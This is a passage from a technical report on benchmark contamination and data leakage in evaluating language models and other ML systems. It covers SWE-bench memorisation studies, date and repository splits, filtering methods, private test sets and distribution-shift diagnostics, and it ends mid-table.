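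Finding a leak in the log does not show how much it raised the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked what web-searching agents found while answering medical exam questions. For 60 of 100 questions from one benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percent, on a set of 149 hard questions. That figure matches the gap between the score on all the questions (24.8 percent) and the score on those where no benchmark-related site appeared in the search results (20.8 percent). But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and on two of the other five benchmarks, the score was higher on the questions without benchmark-related sites than on the full set. Rerunning the same questions with the leaking pages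 blocked, using the log to identify them, would give a better estimate.

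## Accounting for what the base model saw in pretraining

### A second date

Neither splitting the data nor filtering the retrieval index changes what the base model saw in pretraining. The evaluator therefore has to track both the split date and the base model's training cutoff.

| When the test example appeared | Could fine-tuning have included it? | Could pretraining have included it? |
|---|---|---|
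| Before the split date | Yes | Yes |
| After the split date, before the training cutoff | No | Yes |
| After both | No | Not if the cutoff is accurate |

The middle row can cover most of a test set. In JavaVulBench's date split, Szolnoki and Antal count 7,194 of the 12,139 test methods (59 percent) as possibly seen in pretraining by Claude Sonnet 4, whose listed cutoff is March 2025. They count none for the small models they fine-tuned, whose cutoffs all precede the test period, so how much of the split is suspect depends on the model being tested.

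### Nineteen screens published after September 2025

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) applies both dates to biological data. In a CRISPR screen, researchers alter thousands of genes, usually one per cell, and record which changes affect an outcome, such as whether cells survive a drug. The model reads a description of a screen and lists the 100 genes it predicts will matter most. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

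The main split is by date, with 1,349 training entries from before 2021, 218 validation entries from 2021 and 334 test entries from later years. This is enough to prevent leakage for a model that learns only from the training entries, but a current language model has probably trained on many of the papers behind the test entries. De Brouwer and colleagues therefore added 19 screens from five papers published between September 2025 and April 2026.

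| Method | Main test set | 19 later screens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | −29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −33% |
| Small network trained on the older screens | 0.057 | 0.066 | +17% |
| Counting how often each gene mattered in older screens | 0.133 | 0.089 | −33% |

De Brouwer and colleagues see a sign of memorisation when they compare the language models with the small network, but the last row makes that doubtful. Counting genes, the method in that row, involves no language model and no pretraining, yet its score also fell by a third. Seventeen of the 19 later screens measure molecular signals inside the cell, a type that makes up only about 12 percent of the main test set. Some of the drop, and possibly all of it, could come from the later screens being harder.

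The stronger evidence is a regression of Gemini 3 Pro's scores on publication year, screen type and citation count. Citation count explained most of the apparent effect of publication year. Other papers discuss highly cited screens more often, so the results of those screens are more likely to be in the pretraining data. But screens may also attract citations because their results are clear and fit known biology, which would make the results easier to predict even for a model that had not seen them.

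Gemini 3 Pro still scored well above the small network on the 19 later screens, so memorization does not explain all of the language models' performance.

### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most coding agents were tested on. Each task gives the model a bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the model has fixed the bug and broken nothing else. OpenAI published the set of 500 tasks in August 2024, selecting them from 1,699 candidates after three engineers had reviewed each one.

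OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its 12 source repositories are public and popular, and so are the benchmark's own files. To find out what models had retained, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the task and its solution, and had 15 turns to vary its questions. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the responses contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

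All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines of the real fix, which also check for a missing password. The hint did not mention passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted the deleted code with its comment.
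- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the description and the complete fix, down to the line numbers.

OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks. A model's ability to recite a fix when pressed also doesn't prove that it uses the fix in an ordinary attempt. One case suggests that models do use such knowledge. The tests for a Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model may have remembered only Django's history and nothing about the benchmark, but this is still leakage by the definition used in this report, because a developer working at that point in the repository's history could not have known what the next release would contain.

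Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, counted the tasks that showed signs of leakage. They had people reveal each task's description to a model piece by piece and judge whether its answers contained details not yet revealed. For every model tested, more than 65 percent of the tasks showed signs of leakage, and for more than 18 percent the model recalled specific code from the fix or the tests. The 18 percent figure is more convincing, because the 65 percent figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it can sometimes guess from the description.

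### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the benefit of memory by disguising the repositories. They reworded the bug reports, changed the order of definitions, rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did, and renamed files and identifiers. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

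| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7 | 42.3 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by 0 to 2 points.

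A repository full of odd names is also harder to understand, even for a model that has never seen it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent bug reports. All the tasks were created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that the disguise removes familiarity without adding difficulty, but only weakly, because the model solved so few tasks. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

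The disguise also removes knowledge that may be legitimate. A developer who asks a model for help with Django benefits from its familiarity with Django's names and layout. The lower score is a better guide to how a model will do on an unfamiliar private project, but it probably understates the model's usefulness for future work on Django itself.

### Broken tasks are a separate problem

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates two conditions that a passing score has to meet. The model must not have seen the solution before, and the tests must reject wrong answers. A benchmark can fail either condition alone.

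SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most often, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that weren't in the description. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had struggled with, the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

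Flaws of this kind lower scores. Contamination, which raises scores, can offset this effect, because a model that has memorized the required name can pass a test that a better programmer would fail. If none of the 82 flawed tasks could be solved without contamination, the highest score an uncontaminated model could reach would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so further gains would have come increasingly from the flawed tasks.

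OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the same interrogation found fewer and milder signs of memorization. No model reproduced a complete fix. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Human-supervised AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall.

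The audit did not test for contamination, so the withdrawal is not evidence that SWE-Bench Pro had leaked. However, the best model solved 80.3 percent of the public tasks, about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, but the agents listed that as the main fault in only 30 tasks, or 4.1 percent of the benchmark. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, the reviewers may have been too strict, or the model may have memorized the answer.

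### Filtering out the fixes a model could have seen

Probing a model for memorized data takes effort and can fail. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead infers which fixes were probably in the training data. The method needs only the model's text output, its training cutoff date and the repositories' public history, so it also works on closed models.

The first stage asks whether the model trained on the repository at all. Wu and colleagues look for snippets that occur repeatedly in the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere, with little in the preceding text to suggest it. In the booking project, `bk_clock` might be such a word. They give the model the text before the word and check whether it produces the word in any of many attempts. A model that never trained on the repository will still succeed now and then, with some probability *P*₀. If it succeeds on *k*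 of *n* snippets, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is

*p* = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) · *P*₀ⁱ · (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

With *P*₀ at 0.1, six successes out of 20 give a *p* of 0.011, which is fairly strong evidence that the model has seen the repository. The formula treats the snippets as independent, but snippets from one project are never quite independent, so Wu and colleagues first remove those that resemble each other. They also give more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

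The second stage is to check whether the fix was in the code that the model saw. Developers of language models usually collect recent versions of repositories, so Wu and colleagues check whether the fix was still present in the last version before the training cutoff. They measure how similar that version's code is to the fix, and if the result is unclear, they insert the later code into the faulty version and run the task's tests.

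In tests on three open models whose training data could be inspected, the method had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 across six benchmarks. Older methods, which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to each token, did little better than chance.

Wu and colleagues then applied the two-stage filter to published results on SWE-bench Verified. In the first stage, they found that every repository was in the training data of every closed model, so the outcome depended on the second stage. For the top submission, 174 of the 500 tasks remained after filtering.

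The most striking drop was on tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, where the success rates of all ten of the best submissions fell by 20 to 29 percent of their original values after filtering. But there are only 42 such tasks, and 21 to 25 remained after filtering. The top submission solved 19 of the 42 (45 percent) and 9 of the remaining 25 (36 percent), so two more solved tasks would have almost erased the difference. The agreement among the ten submissions is also weak evidence, since they all attempted nearly the same few tasks and seven of them used models from the Claude 4 family.

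### Has contamination stopped mattering?

Wu and colleagues report that the relative drop over tasks of all lengths shrank from 42.5 percent for models from 2023 to 5.2 percent for models from 2025, and conclude that newer models generalise better. Each figure comes from a single model, GPT-4 for 2023 and Doubao-Seed for 2025. The drop for the other 2025 models was between 8.7 and 14.7 percent.

The same percentage-point drop is also a smaller relative drop when the original score is higher. GPT-4 lost 9.5 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 7.4, which are much closer than their relative drops of 42.5 and 10.3 percent.

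The filter also left a harder set of tasks. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8 percent of the full benchmark but 14 percent of the filtered set for the newest models. Wu and colleagues published counts that can be used to estimate how much this affects scores. The middle column below shows what each model would have scored on the filtered set if it had solved the same share of tasks at each difficulty level as it did on the full benchmark.

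| Model and year | All 500 tasks (%) | Filtered set, expected from difficulty (%) | Filtered set, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2 | 44.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | 62.8 | 59.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | 63.2 | 60.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8 | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8 | 76.3 | 74.7 |

Difficulty accounts for 2.5 to 3.5 points of each model's drop, and for more than half of Doubao-Seed's. The remaining drop still shrinks, from 10.8 points for GPT-4o to 4.3 for GPT-5 and 1.6 for Doubao-Seed, so the trend that Wu and colleagues describe holds, but is weaker.

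The trend is harder to interpret. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all the models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. A task therefore usually passes the filter because developers later rewrote or deleted the fixed code, even though the fix had been public for years. The model's training data may still have included the fix in an older copy of the code, a discussion of the bug or the benchmark's own files. BenchChecker doesn't search for discussions or other text without comparable code. If newer models were trained on nearly all the tasks in some form, their scores on the two groups would also converge, even if the models generalised no better. This is a serious possibility, because Gemini 3 Flash recited a task description from the task's ID in OpenAI's interrogation.

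The filter is still useful for ranking models. Models with the highest original scores also tended to have the highest filtered scores, so the benchmark probably reflected overall progress accurately even where its scores were too high.

### New repositories with old code

The simplest defence against contamination is to test only on material that postdates the model's cutoff. Wu and colleagues tried their first stage on RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark whose latest version follows this approach. It uses repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023, almost all after the reported cutoffs of the three models tested. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 15 percent of the repositories showed strong signs of memorisation, though their counts are slightly lower, at 68 to 82 of 580 repositories, or 12 to 14 percent.

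A few of the flagged repositories are probably false alarms, since a test at the 5 percent level can flag up to 29 of 580 repositories by chance. Copied code can explain most of the others. One repository flagged for all three models bundles Java projects used for teaching, and GitHub has hosted a similar project under the same name since 2018. In Wu and colleagues' controlled tests, reused code caused 90 percent of the false alarms on new repositories.

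A repository's creation date is a poor guide to the age of its code, which may have been copied from older projects. A bug report filed last week is also a new task, even if the project is ten years old. The evaluator should date the task itself and run a near-duplicate search to find older copies of the code involved.

### How reliable is a stated cutoff?

A cutoff date can be wrong or misleading. Some developers don't publish one, and in those cases Wu and colleagues assumed it fell three months before the model's release. Cutoff dates can also differ between sources. Szolnoki and Antal list a cutoff of June 2024 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, whereas Wu and colleagues treat repositories from late 2023 as newer than the training data of its smaller version. If June 2024 is right for both versions, the smaller one could have trained on some of the RepoBench repositories.

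Even an accurate training cutoff marks only the latest date in the data. A model's knowledge of a particular project may end much earlier, at what might be called its effective cutoff. Training collections contain many old copies of code. Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2 for fixes that were missing from a project's latest version before the cutoff but present somewhere in the data. These made up about 3 percent of the fixes in three Python benchmarks and 10 to 12 percent in three Java benchmarks. They attribute the higher Java figures to outdated copies in forks and other projects.

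If the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, the evaluator discards usable test items, which only makes the results less precise. But if a developer added newer material in a later stage of training, items dated after the stated cutoff may have leaked. Leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test item gives some protection. An evaluator can also test the effective cutoff directly, for example by asking the model about changes in successive releases of a library and noting where its answers stop being correct. The result applies only to that library and others with similar coverage in the training data.

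### When newer items are not harder

In the JavaVulBench audit, Szolnoki and Antal tested eight language models on 200 methods from the date split. Most models had a higher F1 on the methods published after their cutoff than on the whole sample. If contamination raised scores on every benchmark, they should have done worse on those later methods.

| Model | Whole sample | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
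| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older methods are harder. They may be right, but the sample is small. If the sample has the same proportions as the full data, about 81 of Claude Sonnet 4's 200 methods come from after the model's cutoff, and only about 14 of those are vulnerable, so one or two more correct answers would change F1 noticeably. The table also understates any difference between old and new methods, because the whole sample includes the newer ones.

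Another reason to expect little contamination here is that the answer in vulnerability detection is a label, and most copies of a method in the training data come without one. A model could memorize a method without learning that someone later found a flaw in it, whereas in a bug-fixing task the memorized code is itself the answer.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) also looked for an effect of dates in *InteractBench* and found no sharp one. Their benchmark has 322 programming-contest problems in which the program has to ask a judge for information before it can answer. For six models, they plotted the average success rate on all problems from a given year onwards, and it changed gradually as they moved that year forward.

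A plot of this kind can hide a break, because each point averages over that year and all later years. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems from each year from 2020 to 2025, and a model solves 60 percent of the problems from 2020 to 2023 and 40 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. The plotted rate goes from 53 percent to 52, 50, 47 and then 40, so a sudden fall of 20 points looks like a gentle slope with one slightly steeper step. Plotting each year separately would show the break, but the points would be noisier.

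Comparing one model's scores before and after its cutoff always mixes the effect of memorisation with changes in difficulty. Adding a model with a different cutoff helps to separate the two. Suppose the older model's pretraining data end in 2023 and the newer model's in 2025. On problems from 2024, which only the newer model could have seen, the older model solves 40 percent and the newer one 60 percent. On problems from after both cutoffs, they solve 35 and 45 percent respectively. The newer model's lead is 10 points larger on the problems it could have memorised, which gives a rough estimate of contamination. This assumes that the lead would otherwise have been the same in both periods. The gene-counting method in *AssayBench* can take the older model's place in this comparison, since it has no pretraining.

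### Benchmarks that keep adding new tasks

Any fixed test set eventually predates the training cutoffs of new models. Some benchmarks therefore add recent tasks regularly. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live take theirs from bug reports in repositories, and LiveCodeBench takes its tasks from programming contests. A new version of InteractBench comes out twice a year, and De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add new screens to AssayBench every quarter.

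Testing a model on items from after its cutoff works only if the evaluator keeps a date for each item. The SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026 were new to GPT-5.4-mini, but a model trained in the autumn of 2026 may have seen them all. To compare several models fairly, the evaluator has to use items from after the latest of their cutoffs, which can mean discarding much of the data. JavaVulBench's date split has 10,623 methods from after GPT-4o's cutoff, but only 4,945 of them can be used to compare GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.

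Small monthly sets also give imprecise scores. With 110 tasks and a success rate of 17 percent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, without accounting for tasks that share a repository. Chen and colleagues add that refreshed benchmarks cover a limited range of problems, which is one reason they disguised old tasks instead of relying on new ones.

An evaluator cannot infer contamination from the gap between a model's scores on an old benchmark and a new one. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3 percent of the newer SWE-rebench tasks. Memorization may explain some of that difference, but the two sets come from different repositories and their tasks were selected differently. Even within a single refreshed benchmark, scores can fall from one month to the next because the new tasks are harder.

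Engineers reviewed SWE-bench Verified, but they still let many flawed tasks through. OpenAI attributes such flaws to the source material, since developers write bug reports and tests for colleagues who can ask questions. A benchmark built quickly from similar material is likely to have the same problems, although OpenAI also found that current models are good at spotting them.

### Keeping the test private

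Instead of using new tasks, evaluators can keep tasks secret. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write from scratch and don't publish. It gives GDPval as an example, in which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. For test sets that have to be public, it recommends putting the files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the files from their training data. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation, because anyone can repost the contents without the password or the string.

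OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public portion because it could read them, but outsiders can't check a hidden set this way. Readers have to trust whoever holds the hidden set, and that holder may also sell one of the models under test. An independent holder is easier to trust, and can publish a sample of the tasks, the number of repositories and the results of an outside audit while keeping the rest hidden. Testing can also expose the hidden tasks, because running a model through a company's servers sends the company every question. The holder therefore needs an agreement that the company won't store the questions or train on them.

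A company that plans to use a model on its own closed code already has a private test set. If the code has never left the company, the base model's cutoff hardly matters, and an ordinary date split is enough to estimate how well the model will perform on future work in that code. The evaluator should leave out open-source files that developers copied into the project and code they sent to outside AI services, since the base model may have seen either in pretraining.

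## Checking a finished split and explaining a drop in score

### Counting what the two sides share

The quickest way to check a split before training on it is to count the test examples that share a repository, author or commit with the training set, or that have a near-duplicate in it. Counting test examples works better than counting repositories because one shared repository may supply a third of the test set.

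Whether the overlap between training and test data should be zero depends on the split. In a repository split, the two sets should share no repositories, but in a date split for known projects, every test example should come from a repository that also appears in the training data. Author counts need the most care because developers work on several projects and use several e-mail addresses. Shared authors are a leak only if the model is meant for teams whose code it has never trained on.

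Overlap usually raises a score, but it can also lower it.

| What the two sides share | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Repository | Higher, through names and conventions |
| Author | Higher, through personal habits, though probably by less |
| Commit | Higher, because changes made together often have related answers |
| Near-duplicates with the same answer | Higher, especially for models that memorise well |
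| Near-duplicates with different answers | Possibly lower, because the model may repeat the wrong answer |
| Time period | Usually higher, but lower if the model uses names that did not exist yet |

The evaluator should then compare the latest training date with the earliest test date, both overall and within each project, and check how long the test period is. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs such checks on data for recommender systems. The paper reports that in MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings, the newest tenth of the ratings covers about 76 percent of the dataset's time span, or more than two years. A score from that test set mixes predictions for the next week with predictions for two years later. More than half of the ratings also share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, so nobody can tell which came first.

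### Copying the nearest training answer

Counting overlapping examples shows that overlap exists, but not whether it raises the score. A simple baseline that finds the most similar training input for each test example and submits its answer can show what copying alone would score. NNGen, which came first under the random split in Tao and colleagues' study of commit messages, works this way.

The same search also shows how the model's score varies with similarity to the training data:

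```
for x in test:
    n = most_similar(x.input, train)
    x.similarity = similarity(x.input, n.input)
    x.copying    = score(n.answer, x.answer)
    x.before     = score(base_model(x.input), x.answer)
    x.after      = score(tuned_model(x.input), x.answer)
```

The evaluator sorts the test examples into bands by similarity and averages the scores in each band. The results below are invented.

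| Similarity to nearest training input | Test examples | Copying | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 400 | 2 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 400 | 10 | 34 | 44 |
| Above 0.7 | 200 | 55 | 40 | 75 |

The tuned model scores 39 points higher in the top band than in the bottom one. Training on similar examples doesn't explain all of that difference, because the base model also scores 10 points higher in the top band. Those examples are probably easier, as copied boilerplate often is. The gain from fine-tuning is a better measure of the effect of similar examples, and it rises from 6 points in the bottom band to 35 in the top one. If fine-tuning had added 6 points everywhere, the overall score would have been about 40 instead of 47, so roughly 7 points depend on having similar examples in training. Whether those points count as leakage depends on whether the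 training data will also contain examples similar to those the model handles in use.

A split can still leak information when the copying baseline scores low, because a trained model can use a project's naming habits or its rate of security fixes, which the baseline can't.

In recommender data, the simplest form of copying is to suggest the item a user has just clicked. Volodkevich and colleagues trained a model on Diginetica, a dataset of clicks in an online shop, with and without immediate repeats. They measured NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for placing the right item near the top of ten suggestions. Keeping the repeats raised the score from 0.144 to 0.212. But the model trained with repeats scored only 0.136 on targets that weren't repeats, so its higher overall score came from predicting repeat clicks.

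The last check is to group the examples by a larger unit and train again. If the score falls, as it did when Gurov moved from files to commits, the smaller groups may have left related examples on both sides of the split. A drop at the repository level may only reflect the loss of project history that the tool is supposed to have. Each regrouping needs another training run, so it makes sense to start with a small model.

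### Altered citations and later clicks

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark for tools that detect made-up references in scientific papers. Each fake is based on a real paper, but some details are wrong, such as the author list or a word or two of the title. Kim and colleagues checked whether the correct reference to the same paper appears elsewhere in the benchmark. The two public sets don't overlap in this way, but 109 of the 244 fakes in the hidden test set (45 percent) are based on a paper whose correct reference is in the public data. The same is true of 68 of the 121 fakes in a smaller stress test.

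To find this overlap, the evaluator needs a record of the paper behind each fake.

A tool tuned on the public data could recognise a fake because it has memorised the correct authors or title. This would help because swapped authors and slightly changed titles are the hardest fakes for almost every model Kim and colleagues tested. If a tool caught 90 percent of the 109 overlapping fakes and 70 percent of the other 135, it would catch 79 percent of the fakes in the hidden set, 9 points more than on unfamiliar papers. The overlap could also lower the score if the tool has learned that a paper is genuine and misses the altered detail. Separate scores for the 109 and the 135 would help show which effect is stronger. The overlap doesn't affect the benchmark's main comparison, which uses a public set.

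Volodkevich and colleagues found temporal leakage in Diginetica when they split it with leave-one-out, a common method that holds out each user's last click and trains on the rest. Each user's own clicks stay in order, but the training data includes clicks that other users made after the held-out click. A model could learn from those later clicks which products were about to become popular. The training and test periods overlapped completely, and leakage affected 89 percent of the targets.

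The 89 percent is the share of exposed targets, not the amount by which the score is too high. When Volodkevich and colleagues switched from leave-one-out to a date split, NDCG@10 on Diginetica fell 13 percent, from 0.166 to 0.144. On MovieLens-1M it fell by half, from 0.186 to 0.091, and on Dressipi, a dataset from a fashion shop, it rose slightly. These changes don't measure the leak either, because the two splits have different test examples.

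### Why the drop is not the size of the leak

Suppose a model scores 70 percent with a random split and 50 percent with a date split. Leakage could account for all 20 points of the drop or only a few, since at least four other causes can lower the date-split score.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Delete copies and related examples from the training set, then retrain |
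| Distribution shift | Compare older with newer training data, both from before the test period |
| Harder test items | Use the same test items for both scores |
| Less training data | Cut both training sets to the same size |
| Chance | Calculate clustered errors and repeat the split |

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of harder items with photographs of wheat fields. A model trained to find wheat heads in pictures from Europe does worse on pictures from North America. Part of the difference may arise because wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. A model trained on North American pictures would have the same difficulty.

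They therefore recommend keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training data, as Nie and colleagues did with their shared test sets. The ideal comparison would train one model on European pictures and another on the same number of North American pictures, then test both on North American pictures. Because there are rarely enough labelled pictures to do this, Koh and colleagues instead replaced some of the European training pictures with North American ones. Accuracy on the North American test was 63.3 percent with the mixture and 49.6 percent with European pictures alone. The test pictures and the size of the training set were the same, so neither can explain the 13.7-point gap.

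One code-completion study did not need a fixed test set because it split thousands of Python repositories at random, which should make new and known repositories equally hard on average. The model correctly predicted 75.4 percent of method and class names in unseen files from its training repositories and 67.9 percent in new repositories.

A fixed test set still doesn't separate leakage from distribution shift. A model trained on pictures from the test region may have learned what wheat looks like there, or it may have trained on a picture of the same field taken a minute earlier. If the gap shrinks a lot after the evaluator removes such closely related pictures from training, they caused much of the gap. The rest comes from general knowledge of the region, which a team could obtain legitimately by collecting new pictures there.

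Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide up the shift itself without retraining the model. Let *P* be the old data, *Q* the new data and *S* the kinds of example common to both. *R*ₚ(*x*) is the model's average error on examples like *x* in the old data, and *R*_Q(*x*) the same in the new data. The increase in error is then

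E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_P[*R*ₚ] = (E_S[*R*ₚ] − E_P[*R*ₚ]) + E_S[*R*_Q − *R*ₚ] + (E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_Q]).

The first bracket is large if the new data contain more of the familiar examples that the model already found hard. The middle term is large if familiar examples now have different answers, for instance if a team has started to label every crash as a security flaw. The last bracket is large if the model does badly on unfamiliar examples, such as calls to a new library. To find the common ground *S*, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, and give the most weight to examples it cannot identify as either old or new.

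The formula has no term for leakage. If the held-out old examples have copies in the training set, *R*ₚ comes out too low, and much of the leak's effect will look like a change in the answers. The evaluator should remove the overlap before trying to explain the remaining drop in score.

### The same comments, different training months

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used a fixed test set to measure the effect of time. The data were 256,173 reader comments from a German newspaper, posted between November 2018 and June 2020, and the classifiers predicted which ones moderators had rejected. One set of classifiers trained only on comments from before the test period, which began in November 2019. The other trained on the same number of comments from the whole 20 months. Both were tested on the same comments, none of which were in either training set.

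F1 was 0.632 with training data from the whole period and 0.590 with earlier data only. The monthly scores show how the gap developed.

| Test month | Trained on the whole period | Trained on earlier months only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The gap widened sharply in March, when the pandemic led commenters to use many words that the older training data lacked. "Corona" appeared about 3,000 times in March and April.

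Comparing the two classifiers suggests that outdated training data caused only part of the fall from 0.655 to 0.473 in the right-hand scores. The other classifier lost 0.121 over the same months, about two thirds as much, so later comments were probably harder to judge anyway. How much of the fall each cause explains is uncertain, because only a third of the other classifier's training data came from the test period and it may have been somewhat outdated too.

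The study doesn't show how much of the gap came from general vocabulary and how much from closely related comments. Some of the frequent new words may be usernames, and a classifier trained on part of an argument between two readers could have an advantage when tested on the rest. Keeping each discussion thread on one side of the split would have tested this. The classifiers used word frequencies, so the gap may be a different size for current language models.

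In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared two models trained to write news headlines, testing both on articles from 2004. One model was trained on articles from 1994 to 1998 and the other on a similar number from 1999 to 2003. ROUGE-2, which measures shared word pairs, was 0.161 for the first and 0.208 for the second. Neither had trained on anything from 2004, so the gap reflects the age of the training data rather than leakage from the test period. Part of the gap came from a change in spelling, as newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S."

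### A baseline from the training period

Many evaluators cannot train a second model on newer data. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, instead use held-out examples from the training period as the baseline. They divide a dataset into periods, hold out 30 percent of each, and train a series of models, each on the remaining data up to a certain period. They define decay as the difference between a model's accuracy on held-out examples from its latest training period and its average accuracy on all later periods.

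One of Holzinger and Colletti's datasets has 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict the student's recorded sex. A large convolutional network, which detects local visual patterns, averaged about 93 percent accuracy on portraits from the training period and 79 percent on later ones. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images fell from 69.3 to 62.3 percent. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that score best at training time lose accuracy fastest.

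That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. Guessing would get about 50 percent, so the convolutional network lost about a third of its advantage over chance (14 of 43 points), while the small network lost slightly more than a third (7 of 19). The convolutional network also remained far more accurate on later portraits, so it would still be the better choice.

Any leak within the training period, such as near-identical photographs, raises the baseline and makes the decay look larger. Later examples may also be harder for every model. Comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same period helps account for this, although here the newer models also have more training data.

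### The dispute over random splits

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about which splits to use. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) objected to testing every new system on the same fixed split. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018. On the standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the taggers ranked in the same order as in the published results, and each scored significantly higher than the one ranked below it.

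Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger significantly outperformed a rival called LAPOS in only one of the 20 and did worse in two. On a version of the data with revised labels, the Stanford tagger never did significantly better and did worse in 14. Gorman and Bedrick suspect that researchers had gradually fitted their systems to the one test set, and that journals and conferences rarely publish a system that fails to beat the record. They recommend repeating comparisons on several random splits and correcting for the number of tests.

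Gorman and Bedrick's results also contain a sign of leakage. Scores were slightly higher on the random splits, which they attribute to shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling would spread that article's sentences across the training and test sets, so a program could learn the word from a training sentence and then label it in a test sentence.

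Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits make systems look better than they are. They compared random splits with adversarial splits, which make the test set as different as possible from the training set, and with new samples, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from the following day. The table gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that each model removed.

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New sample |
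|---|---|---|---|
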